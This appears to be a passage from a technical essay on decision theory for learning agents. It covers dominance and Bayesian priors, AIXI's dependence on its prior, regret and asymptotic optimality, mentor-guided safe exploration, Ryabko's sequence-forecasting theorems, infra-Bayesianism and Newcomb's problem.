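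The agent's prospects range from 0, for no further reward, to 1, for the maximum reward at every later step. If the agent departs from the policy, it expects 0 with probability 100/101 and at most 1 with probability 1/101, so departing is worth less than 0.01. If it follows the policy, its prospects are whatever the starting prior predicts. So the agent follows the policy for as long as that prediction stays above 0.01. It also never learns that departing would go unpunished, because the punishing environment and the starting prior make identical predictions while the agent follows the policy, so its observations can't shift weight from one to the other.

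With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI can stick to a bad policy. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly. AIXI follows a policy that gets only every third bit right, so its average reward is 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

If rewards stop counting after a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many histories to consider. The policy's prospects therefore have a positive minimum, and the threshold can be set below it so that the agent never abandons the policy within that time. So for an agent with a finite lifetime, *every* deterministic policy is the only optimal policy under some universal prior, ignoring what it prescribes for histories it never produces. With an endless lifetime, the result is slightly weaker. For any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost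 exactly what that policy earns in every environment.

So for agents with a finite lifetime, every policy is undominated and acts as if Bayesian. Inferring the second property from the first is valid, but it gives no information about what an agent will do. Shah reached a similar point by choosing the payoff function to fit the policy. Here the payoff is always the sum of rewards, and the result comes from the variety of environments instead.

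### A shorter list

One could exclude the strange environments. A common choice is to keep only those in which the agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, assumes that every situation can be reached from every other.

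This assumption alone doesn't let dominance rule out any policy. The environment in Leike and Hutter's proof could penalize the rival policy for just one step, then give a reward of 0.5 forever whatever the agent does. The penalty does no lasting harm, but the given policy still does better than the rival, provided that the one step counts. Dominance could rule out policies in the original two-lever problem because each lever kept giving the same reward, whatever the agent had done before. That is a fair assumption about some machines, but not about a world that includes other people, wear and tear, and delayed consequences.

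Reversibility does help in another way. Leike reports a theorem of Hutter's about environments in which the agent can see its situation, the next situation depends only on the present one and the action, and no mistake is permanent. If the agent looks further and further ahead over time, a Bayes-optimal policy for this class ends up performing as well as possible, whatever positive prior it starts with. If its horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can still trap it.

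The drawback of a shorter list is that the agent takes no precautions against the states left off it. If the designer leaves T off the list in the two-lever problem, an agent that gives G a probability above 1/3 will try the risky lever at once. If T is the true state, the agent gets nothing.

### A better prior

Requiring a natural prior instead of a contrived-looking dogmatic one still leaves a choice of programming language, because an environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program. This choice matters little for passive prediction, where changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter's results show that an agent that acts has no such guarantee, because its prior can stop it from ever gathering the evidence that would correct that prior.

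It's hard to define what makes a language natural. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for a stable ranking of universal machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists. One could instead require that short programs translate between the chosen language and some reference language. But one would still have to choose a natural reference language, and the requirement may still allow languages that build in the dogmatic prior. With a threshold of 0.01, such a language needs only seven extra bits to run programs from the reference language. Translating in the other direction requires describing the favoured policy, which takes few bits if the policy is to do nothing.

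A training period can't fix an arbitrary prior either. Operators could force the agent to try many actions early on, and the agent would learn that departing from the policy is harmless during training. But some computable environments behave normally throughout training and punish departures only afterwards. If the prior favours one of these, the agent will still expect to be punished for departing from the policy once training ends.

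The argument from dominance was supposed to show that an agent needs a prior, but it doesn't help in choosing one, and on this list that choice determines everything the agent does. A good prior could make an agent behave sensibly, and when some mistakes are permanent, the agent may have little else to rely on. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or is steered into them depends on its prior.

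### Regret

Other standards can be stricter than dominance without using a prior. The *regret* of a policy in a given environment is how far its expected payoff falls short of the highest that any policy could get there. In the five-state table, "safe, then risky" never falls short of the best total by more than 0.5. "Always safe" can fall short by 1, and each of the others by 1.5. So a designer who had to pick one of the six policies and wanted the smallest worst-case regret would pick "safe, then risky".

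Unlike dominance, this standard requires payoffs to be comparable across states. For example, tripling every payoff in B raises the worst-case regret of "safe, then risky" to 1.5, which makes "always safe" the best of the six.

For agents that learn over a long time, the usual aim is *sublinear* regret, where the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. When some mistakes are permanent, no policy can achieve this in every environment. Suppose the first action leads either to a reward of 1 forever or to a reward of 0 forever, and the two possible environments differ only in which action does which. After m steps, an agent that picked wrongly has a regret of m. An agent that picks by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of m/2 in both environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or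 Hell" problem and sorts earlier work by the assumption used to avoid it. Usually the assumption is that all errors are recoverable or that someone periodically resets the agent, neither of which holds when a self-driving car crashes.

Some researchers compare policies by their worst-case payoff instead. "Always safe" does best by this measure, since it gets 1 in all five states. But if every computable environment is allowed, one of them always gives a payoff of 0, so every policy has the same worst case and the measure can't distinguish between them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to small decision problems with a limited set of hypotheses, where it does distinguish between policies.

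### Learning to act optimally

A weaker aim is for the agent to do as well as possible eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two versions of this. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment on the list, the gap between its prospects and the best prospects available from its current position shrinks to zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment on the list, the average of this gap over time shrinks to zero.

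This standard excludes many policies, including AIXI. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no policy that is Bayes-optimal for a universal prior meets even the weak version. In the proof, as Leike presents it, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 every time, and the alternative leads through a long stretch without reward and back to the start. After enough failed attempts, a Bayesian agent stops trying the alternative, because the small remaining chance of something better isn't worth the reward it would give up. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but from then on the long stretch leads to a reward of 1 forever, which the agent never discovers because it keeps choosing the familiar action.

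If an agent lives forever and could face any computable environment, no policy can be both Bayes-optimal for a universal prior and asymptotically optimal. This makes it harder to argue that good agents are Bayesian.

Agents that explore more can meet the standard. *Thompson sampling* picks an environment at random according to the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, and then picks again. Leike proved that the expected gap shrinks to zero in every environment on the list, because the agent always gives the true environment some probability and so keeps returning to the best policy for that environment. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, and the weights on later rewards meet some mild conditions, Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret. No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, but *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal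 Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents a randomising agent that is, provided its horizon is bounded. This agent explores more often when it expects to learn more.

This much exploring can lose a lot of reward. In another of Leike's examples, there are n + 1 levers. The first gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown lever among the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over n pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and loses very little. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other levers before it finds the best one, and loses about n/2.

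The standard has worse problems when mistakes are permanent. The 2019 work points out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step, and gets no reward from then on whatever it does, is asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from its position. Cohen and colleagues prove that if no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. This is because the agent must keep trying everything, since some untried course might always turn out to be better. The agent will therefore either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, and an advanced agent that could no longer destroy itself by any means would have lost most of its powers.

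Recent work on universal agents mostly accepts this trade-off. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally, and recommends adding exploration such as Thompson sampling. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that doesn't model its environment. It predicts the future reward from each action, usually takes the action with the best prediction, and acts at random a fixed fraction of the time. If the predictors it considers include a correct one, the gap between its expected future reward and the best possible eventually stays below any small margin the designer chooses. But an agent that never stops acting at random will sooner or later fall into any trap that stays within a few actions' reach.

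### Asking for help

The other recent approach, by Plaut and colleagues, measures regret against a mentor instead of the best possible policy. They assume that the agent can ask the mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations, and that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Even when mistakes can be permanent and there are infinitely many situations, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, so the agent nearly matches its mentor while asking less and less often.

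Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is a cautious version of AIXI. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large negative reward that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its own prospects look poor, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that on almost all steps the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor, or better, and that it won't be the first to trigger any unprecedented event with a simple enough description.

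As with the dogmatic prior, the agent keeps to familiar actions for fear of a disaster that never happens, but here its mentors choose those actions and can add to them. The agent is therefore only as safe as its mentors, and neither result guarantees that it will find opportunities they miss. If every mentor always pulls the safe lever, an agent that copies them has no regret by this measure, even if the risky lever would have given twice the reward.

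## What if the true environment is not among the states?

A problem is *realizable* if the true environment is one of the states the agent considers. Wald's theorem compares policies only on those states, so if the true environment is not among them, an undominated policy may do very badly. Avoiding dominance can even lead an agent to switch from a good policy to a terrible one.

Suppose that in each round a lamp shows red or green and a bell rings or stays silent, independently of each other and of earlier rounds. The agent guesses the lamp's colour beforehand and scores 1 if it is right. The bell doesn't affect the score. The agent's list contains two environments, A and B, and both are wrong.

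| Environment | Chance that the bell rings | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| The true one | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In ten typical rounds, the bell rings nine times and the lamp shows red nine times. That record is about 175,000 times as probable under A as under B, so an agent that started with equal weights is now almost certain of A. Green is the more likely colour under A, so the agent guesses green and is wrong nine times in ten, and further rounds make it more confident of A.

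An agent that ignored the bell and guessed whichever colour it had seen more often would soon be right nine times in ten. But no prior over A and B makes this policy optimal. Guessing red is optimal only if B has a probability of at least 1/5 given what the agent has seen. After one round with a red lamp and a bell, the policy guesses red, which is optimal only if the prior probability of B was at least 1/2. After one round with a green lamp and no bell, it guesses green, which is optimal only if that prior probability was at most 1/7. By the finite theorem, some other policy therefore dominates this one. A designer who switched to an undominated policy that dominates it would do at least as well in both A and B, but would end up guessing green in the real environment.

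### Forecasting a sequence

Omitting the true environment isn't always this harmful. Mathematicians have worked out the harm most fully for sequence forecasting, and *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) collects many of the results. A source produces an endless sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet. It can be anything from a fair coin to one fixed sequence. Before each symbol appears, the forecaster assigns a probability to every possible symbol. The forecasts have no effect on the sequence. The source is the state, and the forecasting rule is the policy.

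Given the symbols so far, each possible next symbol has a true probability p under the source, and the forecaster gives it a probability q. The loss is the average of log₂(p/q) over these symbols, weighted by p. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measured in bits, and it is zero if the forecast is exactly right. If a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 and the forecaster gives heads 1/2, the loss is 3/4 × log₂(1.5) + 1/4 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits per toss.

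The total loss is the sum of the expected losses over n symbols, and the long-run average loss is the limit of that total divided by n as n grows. If the source is a single fixed sequence, each symbol has a true probability of 1, so a forecaster that always gives 0 and 1 equal chances loses one bit per symbol. The total loss on a fixed sequence depends only on the probability the forecaster gives the whole sequence, because logarithms turn products into sums.

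No forecaster does well on every source. For any forecaster of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by always choosing the symbol it gave the lower probability. The forecaster will lose at least one bit per symbol on that sequence. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the possible sources or compare the forecaster with something else.

A Bayesian forecaster gives each of a set of sources a prior weight and forecasts with the weighted mixture of their probabilities, which is Bayes-optimal for that prior under logarithmic loss. If a source has weight w, the mixture gives any sequence at least w times the probability that the source gives it. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that source's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. For a weight of 1/1000 this is less than 10 bits, however long the sequence and whatever produced the data.

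A Bayesian with a finite or countable list forecasts nearly as well as the best item on it, even if the truth isn't on the list. Sometimes that is good enough. For example, a mixture over coins with rational biases also handles a coin whose chance of heads is 1/√2, because using the rational bias 0.7 adds less than 0.0002 bits of loss per toss, and other rational biases come closer still. The guarantee also holds for the agent with the lamp, but it doesn't help the agent act well. A forecasts better than B, losing about 0.8 bits per round to B's 2.5, and the agent's total loss stays within one bit of A's. But A is ahead only because it predicts the bell better, and the agent's score depends on the lamp. We can infer little from a forecasting guarantee about how well an agent acts unless its forecasts are good on the matters it acts on.

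### When the truth is in the set

If the true source is in the set, Bayesian forecasting can do nearly as well as any other method. *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (Ryabko, 2018) proves that for any set of sources, however large, and any forecaster, some Bayesian mixture over countably many members of the set has a total loss at most 8 log₂ n bits, plus a smaller term, above that forecaster's. The bound holds for every source in the set and every sequence length n. For a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol.

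The proof constructs the prior from the forecaster that it has to match:

1. Fix a length n. For each source in the set, group the possible sequences into bands, according to how many times more probable the source makes them than the forecaster does.
2. Within a band, pick the source whose sequences have the highest total probability under the forecaster. Then pick the source that adds the most to what the first one covers, and so on. The added pieces don't overlap, so after m picks no source can have more than about 1/m of the forecaster's probability left uncovered.
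3. In a band where the sources make sequences 2^b times as probable, roughly 2^b picks cover nearly everything. Even the last pick gets a weight of about 2^−b, which cancels its advantage of 2^b over the forecaster. The mixture therefore does about as well as the forecaster.
4. Combine the mixtures for all lengths and bands, with slowly decreasing weights. The logarithmic cost comes mostly from these weights.

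Suppose, for example, that the set contains every fixed sequence in which the share of 1s approaches 1/3. A forecaster that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 loses about 0.92 bits per symbol, and no forecaster can guarantee a lower average loss on every sequence in the set. A mixture of countably many members does equally well, even though each member assigns probability 1 to a single sequence. Only about 2^(0.92n) beginnings of length n have roughly the right share of 1s, so the mixture can include one sequence for each beginning, with a weight of about 2^(−0.92n). Its loss over the first n symbols is then about 0.92n bits.

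The theorem gives no general method for finding a good prior, and a bad one can lead to much larger losses. For example, a mixture can combine sources that each produce some number k of 0s and then only 1s. If the data turn out to be all 0s, the mixture loses about 11 bits over the first thousand symbols with weights proportional to 1/k², but 999 bits with weights of 2^−k.

Some extra loss can also be unavoidable. One example is the set of fixed sequences that contain only 0s from some point on. A forecaster that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss loses exactly n bits on the first n symbols of each sequence. Under any Bayesian prior over this set, the sequences with a 1 at or after some late position have a total weight of at most 1/1000. For any length n beyond that position, the 2^(n−1) beginnings that end in 1 share this weight, so the Bayesian loses at least about n + 9 bits on one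 of them. The same argument works with any positive number smaller than 1/1000, so the extra loss grows without bound, though perhaps extremely slowly. Whether it ever has to grow as fast as log n is an open question.

This shouldn't worry a Bayesian much. If the prior gives each of these sequences some weight, the Bayesian's total loss on any one of them stays below a fixed number, while the coin-tosser's loss keeps growing. The Bayesian falls behind only if we pick a different sequence for each length.

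*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) replaces risk with long-run average loss and gives a version of Wald's theorem with no conditions on the set of sources. For every forecaster, some Bayesian mixture does at least as well on every source in the set, so the Bayesian mixtures form an essentially complete class.

The other half of Wald's picture fails because there may be no undominated forecasters. Suppose every forecaster has a positive long-run loss on at least one source in the set. Take any forecaster and mix it half and half with a source on which its long-run loss is positive. The mixture's total loss is at most one bit more than the original forecaster's on every source, and at most one bit on the chosen source. One bit makes no difference to the long-run average, so the mixture dominates the original. The mixture can be dominated in the same way. Every forecaster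 is therefore dominated, including every Bayesian one.

If some forecaster's long-run loss vanishes on every source in the set, then all forecasters with this property are undominated and tie with each other, even if one of them makes a million useless forecasts first. The long-run standard is therefore either impossible to meet or unaffected by any finite number of useless forecasts.

Infinite lists of states cause a different problem in ordinary statistics, where an undominated policy, such as reporting a noisy measurement unchanged, may be only a limit of Bayes-optimal policies. Duanmu and Roy address this by allowing priors with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A policy is *extended admissible* if no other policy beats it by at least some fixed positive amount in every state. They prove that a policy with finite risks is extended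 admissible exactly when its average risk under some such prior is within an infinitesimal of the best. In the measurement problem, under a normal prior with variance K, the average risk of reporting the measurement unchanged is 1/(K + 1) above the best, which is infinitesimal if K is infinite. But extended admissibility is weaker than being undominated. With three or more unknown numbers, reporting the measurements unchanged is still extended admissible, even though the James–Stein estimator dominates it. To show that a policy is undominated, Duanmu and Roy also require continuous risks and a prior that gives the neighbourhood of every state far more probability than the gap between the policy's average risk and the best.

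### When the truth may lie outside the set

If the source may lie outside the set, one has to decide what counts as success. Ryabko (2010), in *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction*, illustrates the choice with Markov chains, which are sources whose next symbol depends only on their present condition. A forecaster might have any of these aims:

- If the source is a Markov chain, the long-run average loss should vanish.
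- If some Markov chain forecasts the source with vanishing loss, the forecaster should do so too.
- Whatever the source is, the forecaster should do as well in the long run as the best Markov chain.

Each aim is at least as hard as the one before it. For any set of models, if a forecaster can achieve either of the first two aims, so can a Bayesian mixture over the set. The third aim is much harder. A mixture can achieve it for the set of all sources with finite memory, but no forecaster can achieve it for the set of all *stationary* sources, whose statistics don't change over time.

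No forecaster can match the best stationary source on all data. For every fixed sequence, some stationary source forecasts it with vanishing loss per symbol, so a forecaster that matched the best source would have to do the same for every sequence, which is impossible. One such source has a hidden counter that produces the sequence's jth symbol when it is at j, then moves to j + 1 with probability j²/(j + 1)² and otherwise returns to 1. Starting from 1, the counter makes n moves without returning with probability 1/(n + 1)², so the source's total loss on the first n symbols is at most 2 log₂(n + 1) bits plus a constant.

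For some sets, the third aim is achievable, but not by a Bayesian with a prior over the set. Ryabko (2016), in *Things Bayes can't do*, proves this with the following construction:

1. Take all sequences of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s approaches 1/3 at a suitable rate. Call these sequences *typical*.
2. Build one model for each typical sequence. As long as the data match its sequence, the model gives 1 a probability of 1/3 and 0 a probability of 2/3. Once the data have departed from its sequence, the model is certain that every later symbol will be a 2.
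3. Let the set contain all these models, and let the source be one typical sequence. The source is not in the set, because it is certain of every symbol and the models are not.

The model built for the true sequence loses about 0.92 bits per symbol. Every other model's loss becomes infinite, because the model eventually gives probability 1 to a 2 that doesn't occur. A forecaster outside the set can match the best model without knowing the sequence if it always gives 1 a probability of 1/3. Ryabko combines this forecaster with others that handle different data, including endless 2s, so that in the long run the combination does as well as the best model on any source.

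A Bayesian mixture over the set does much worse. Each time a symbol appears, some of the models are built for sequences with a different symbol at that point. They had assigned the actual symbol a probability of 1/3 or 2/3, so it doesn't rule them out, but they now assign probability 1 to a 2 coming next. The next symbol eliminates them, but by then other models have departed from the data in the same way, so the mixture keeps wasting probability on 2s.

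The Bayesian's best prior weights the typical sequences by their probability under flips of a coin with a 1/3 chance of 1. The mixture then gives 2 a probability of 2/3 after each 1, and 1/3 after each 0. The probability wasted on 2 adds another 0.92 bits per symbol to the average loss, for a total of 1.84. A forecaster that gave all three symbols equal probabilities would lose only 1.58. Ryabko proves that no prior over the set reduces the average loss over typical sequences below 1.84, so the difference remains however much data arrives.

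This can happen only if the set is uncountable. In a countable set, every model could have a fixed positive weight, and the extra loss would be a fixed number of bits. Here the prior has to divide its weight among about 2^(0.92n) beginnings, while each model already gives its own sequence a probability of only about 2^(−0.92n). Ryabko argues that other general ways of combining models, such as the weighting schemes used for expert advice, fail for the same reason.

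The result is consistent with good forecasters being Bayesian. The rule that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 is itself a Bayesian mixture, with a prior over the typical sequences instead of the models, so the better forecaster still acts as if Bayesian, but for a different list of states. The result contradicts the assumption that one can write down a set of useful models, put a good prior on it, and rely on Bayes' rule to get the best out of them.

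### Enlarging the set

A defender of the Bayesian approach can reply that the set was too small. In Ryabko's example, adding, with a prior weight of 1/1000, the forecaster that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 would solve the problem with fewer than 10 bits of extra loss. More generally, Ryabko recommends enlarging the set until it includes the true source, even if no forecaster can then bring the long-run loss to zero.

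One can do this by treating whatever one doesn't understand as arbitrary. If a series is predictable only after rain or a fall in prices, the set should contain every source that follows the known pattern after those events, whatever it does at other times. Fair coin tosses are a good prior for the arbitrary part. This would also solve the problem of the agent with the lamp, if its designer knew that the bell's behaviour was uncertain. If A and B both included the same fair-coin model of the bell, the bell's record would no longer favour either.

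Using a larger set of states is good advice for a statistician who can tell which parts of a model to trust. But a larger set weakens the guarantees, and if it contains every sequence of 0s and 1s, no forecaster can guarantee a loss below one bit per symbol. An agent also needs a prior it can compute with, and Ryabko's theorems prove only that a good one exists. The theorems cover only forecasting, and Ryabko leaves open how far they extend to agents whose actions affect what they see.

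An agent with limited computing power can't always enlarge its set enough to include the true environment. Suppose a program forecasts a sequence of 0s and 1s. A slightly larger program can run the forecaster and output whichever symbol it gives the lower probability. The forecaster then loses at least one bit on every symbol. A Bayesian mixture that gave this source positive weight w would lose at most log₂(1/w) bits in total, so the source can't be in the forecaster's set. Every forecaster that a computer can run therefore leaves out some source that a computer could produce. A mixture over all computable environments avoids this only because no program can run it.

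The source in this argument needs only a little more computing power than the forecaster. A trading program, for instance, may face rivals on larger machines that run a copy of it and bet against its forecasts. Ordinary complexity causes similar trouble without an opponent, because an agent much smaller than its world can't work out in detail what most full hypotheses about that world predict. It has to use simplified models, and may have no way of telling which simplifications matter. (An agent that is part of its world would also have to model itself.)

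### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020 as a theory for agents that can't list the true environment. In this theory a hypothesis is a set of environments instead of a single one. For example, it can contain every environment in which the lamp shows red with chance 0.9, whatever the bell does. The set must be convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. A policy's value under a hypothesis is its lowest expected payoff in any environment in the set. An agent with several hypotheses gives them prior weights and picks the policy with the highest weighted average of these worst-case values. If every hypothesis contains only one environment, this is ordinary Bayesian decision-making.

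Suppose the agent with the lamp has two hypotheses, that the chance of red is 0.4 and that it is 0.9. Both allow the bell to do anything. The agent's best policy ignores the bell, because the bell could behave the same way under both hypotheses. So the agent learns from the lamp alone and soon guesses red, although it has no full description of the true environment.

The Bayesian with a fair-coin model of the bell would do the same, but the two approaches differ when the arbitrary part affects the payoff. Suppose an agent repeatedly picks heads or tails and scores 1 if its opponent picks the same. If it models the opponent as a fair coin, every policy averages 1/2, so always picking heads is Bayes-optimal. An opponent who notices the pattern will win every round. An infra-Bayesian agent that leaves the opponent's behaviour unspecified will pick at random each time, which guarantees an average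 of 1/2 as long as the opponent can't foresee the random choice.

Worst-case reasoning can make an agent abandon its plans, as it did for the agent that planned to match the coin toss but guessed at random once it had seen the coin. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by changing how the agent updates. For each environment, the agent keeps the probability of what it has seen, without scaling it up to 1, and adds a constant for the payoff it would have received if it had seen something else.

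In the coin problem, suppose a right answer is worth 1, the plan is to name 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails, and the coin lands heads. If the bias is 1/4, heads had probability 1/4, and the constant is 3/4 because the plan would have been right after tails. If the bias is 3/4, heads had probability 3/4, and the constant is 0 because the plan would have been wrong after tails.

| Choice after heads | Value if the bias is 1/4 | Value if the bias is 3/4 | Worst case |
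|---|---|---|---|
| Name 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Name 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 7/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The agent sticks to its plan. In the full theory, a hypothesis is a set of pairs, each made up of an unscaled measure and a constant. Kosoy and Appel call this set an *infradistribution* if it also meets some technical conditions.

If the true environment belongs to one of the agent's hypotheses, the agent's expected payoff is at least its policy's worst-case value under that hypothesis. The strength of this guarantee depends on whether the agent can learn which hypothesis applies. If some policy comes within a small ε of the best achievable worst-case value for every hypothesis, then the agent's policy comes within ε/w of the best value for any hypothesis with prior weight w, since otherwise the first policy would have a higher prior-weighted average. Permanent mistakes can make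 such a policy impossible, just as they do for ordinary learners. The benchmark is also lower than in ordinary learning, because it is the best payoff the hypothesis can guarantee, and the true environment might allow much more.

Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. The true environment no longer has to be on the list, but some partial description on the list must be true of it. If all the descriptions are false, the guarantee doesn't apply. A very broad description is more likely to be true, but may guarantee almost nothing. As of 2026, the theory has no general method for choosing descriptions that are both true and useful. It is also unclear how well an agent could compute with them. Appel and Kosoy published regret bounds in 2025 for a broad class of problems of this kind, but their upper and lower bounds don't match, and they didn't address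 computational efficiency.

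## What if the state depends on the agent's policy?

Wald's states are fixed before the statistician acts. A coin's bias doesn't change because someone guesses it, so we can hold the state constant and compare two policies within it. If the agent's policy influences the state, this comparison ignores that influence and can favor a policy that does much worse.

Spencer and Wells give an example in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. An extortionist threatens to smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. A new windshield costs $1,000. If the states are "broken when she returns" and "intact when she returns", refusing leaves her $10 better off in each, so it dominates paying. But she has excellent reason to believe the threat, so she should obviously pay.

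The remedy is to make the state the extortionist's rule, which he settled before she chose:

| Extortionist's rule | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Smash only if she refuses | $10 | $1,000 |
| Never smash | $10 | $0 |
| Always smash | $1,010 | $1,000 |

Now neither choice dominates. If she can rule out "always smash", paying is Bayes-optimal when the threat has at least a 1/100 chance of being genuine.

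For an agent that acts many times, the definition of a state already includes this remedy, because each state is a whole environment, including its reactions to the agent's moves. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) calls such an environment *reactive*, and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* counts adversaries as environments. An opponent who studies every past move is still a single state, as long as the opponent reacts only to the moves and not to the policy behind them.

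The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general requirement that states be independent of the agent's acts. People disagree about what counts as independence when something in the environment can predict the agent.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

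| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each state, so it dominates one-boxing and is Bayes-optimal for every prior over the two states. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about either kind of agent, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000. One-boxers average more whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

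A prior over the contents of the box can't represent this difference, because it assigns the same probability to the box being full whichever choice the agent makes. The box is full for 99 per cent of one-boxers but only 1 per cent of two-boxers.

We can treat the predictor like the extortionist and make its rule the state. The payoffs then belong to policies, which the predictor knows in advance:

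| Predictor's rule | One-boxing policy | Two-boxing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the box only for one-boxers | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Always fill it | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Never fill it | $0 | $1,000 |
| Fill it only for two-boxers | $0 | $1,001,000 |

One-boxing is now undominated, because it does better than two-boxing under the first rule. If the last rule has probability zero, one-boxing is Bayes-optimal when the first has probability at least 1/1000. If the list contains only predictors that are more than 50.05 per cent accurate about both kinds of agent, one-boxing dominates two-boxing.

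### The choice of states

Defenders of two-boxing accept that one-boxers end up richer. They reply that the problem rewards irrationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports. The million is either there or not when the agent chooses, and leaving the $1,000 behind doesn't change that.

They can say this and still advise the moviegoer to pay. *Causal decision theory* judges an act by its effects, so it allows only states that the agent can't causally influence. The moviegoer can influence what happens to her windshield, but nobody can influence what a predictor did yesterday. The philosopher David Lewis took the states to be *dependency hypotheses*, full accounts of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. The extortionist's rule fits this description. In Newcomb's problem, the present act has no effect on the opaque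 box, so the only hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty. The predictor's rule describes how the contents depend on the agent's policy, rather than how they depend causally on its present act.

The states can also be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 and $0, and two-boxing pays $1,000 and $1,001,000, so neither dominates. With a probability of 0.99 on "right", the averages are again $990,000 and $11,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that dominance still decides the choice, because one accurate representation of the problem in which an option dominates is enough. But "broken" and "intact" describe the windshield accurately too, so a two-boxer needs a further reason, the causal one, to trust one table and reject the other.

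*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) argues that dominance and expected utility only seem to conflict here because the game hasn't been specified. It describes two reasoners, Realist, who believes he can make his choice independent of the prediction, and Fearful, who believes he can't. Each reasons correctly about the game he thinks he is playing, and it wouldn't matter if the predictor made its "prediction" afterwards by observing the choice. This explains the apparent conflict well, but the agent still has to decide which game it is in.

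So the choice of states already assumes a decision theory, and dominance can't be a neutral starting point. Demski liked the complete class argument because it helps the agent, but in Newcomb's problem a two-boxer can show a one-boxer how to gain $1,000 whatever is in the box, and a one-boxer can show a two-boxer how to gain far more from every reliable predictor. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* states the dominance principle with the condition that the choice can't causally affect the state, then discusses the "uncomfortable fact" that people who follow it in Newcomb's problem miss out on the money.

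An agent that maximises expected payoff normally has no reason to depart from its plan, but it may have one if someone else can work out the plan. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chances, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can work out Alice's plan. If she never shows her card, he says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. If she shows only Low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob recognises a hidden card as High and she loses $1, for an average of 50 cents. Never showing is therefore the better plan, but once she holds a Low card, she could save 25 cents by showing it.

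*Updateless decision theory* recommends following the plan that looked wisest beforehand. This suits Wald's setup, in which the agent chooses a policy once. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation, whereas a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities.

### Predictors that read probabilities

Evaluating policies instead of acts keeps one-boxing from being ruled out, but it can invalidate another step in Wald's proof. The separating-line argument requires the payoff of a mixture of policies to be the average of their payoffs, weighted by the mixing probabilities. This may not hold if a predictor responds to those probabilities.

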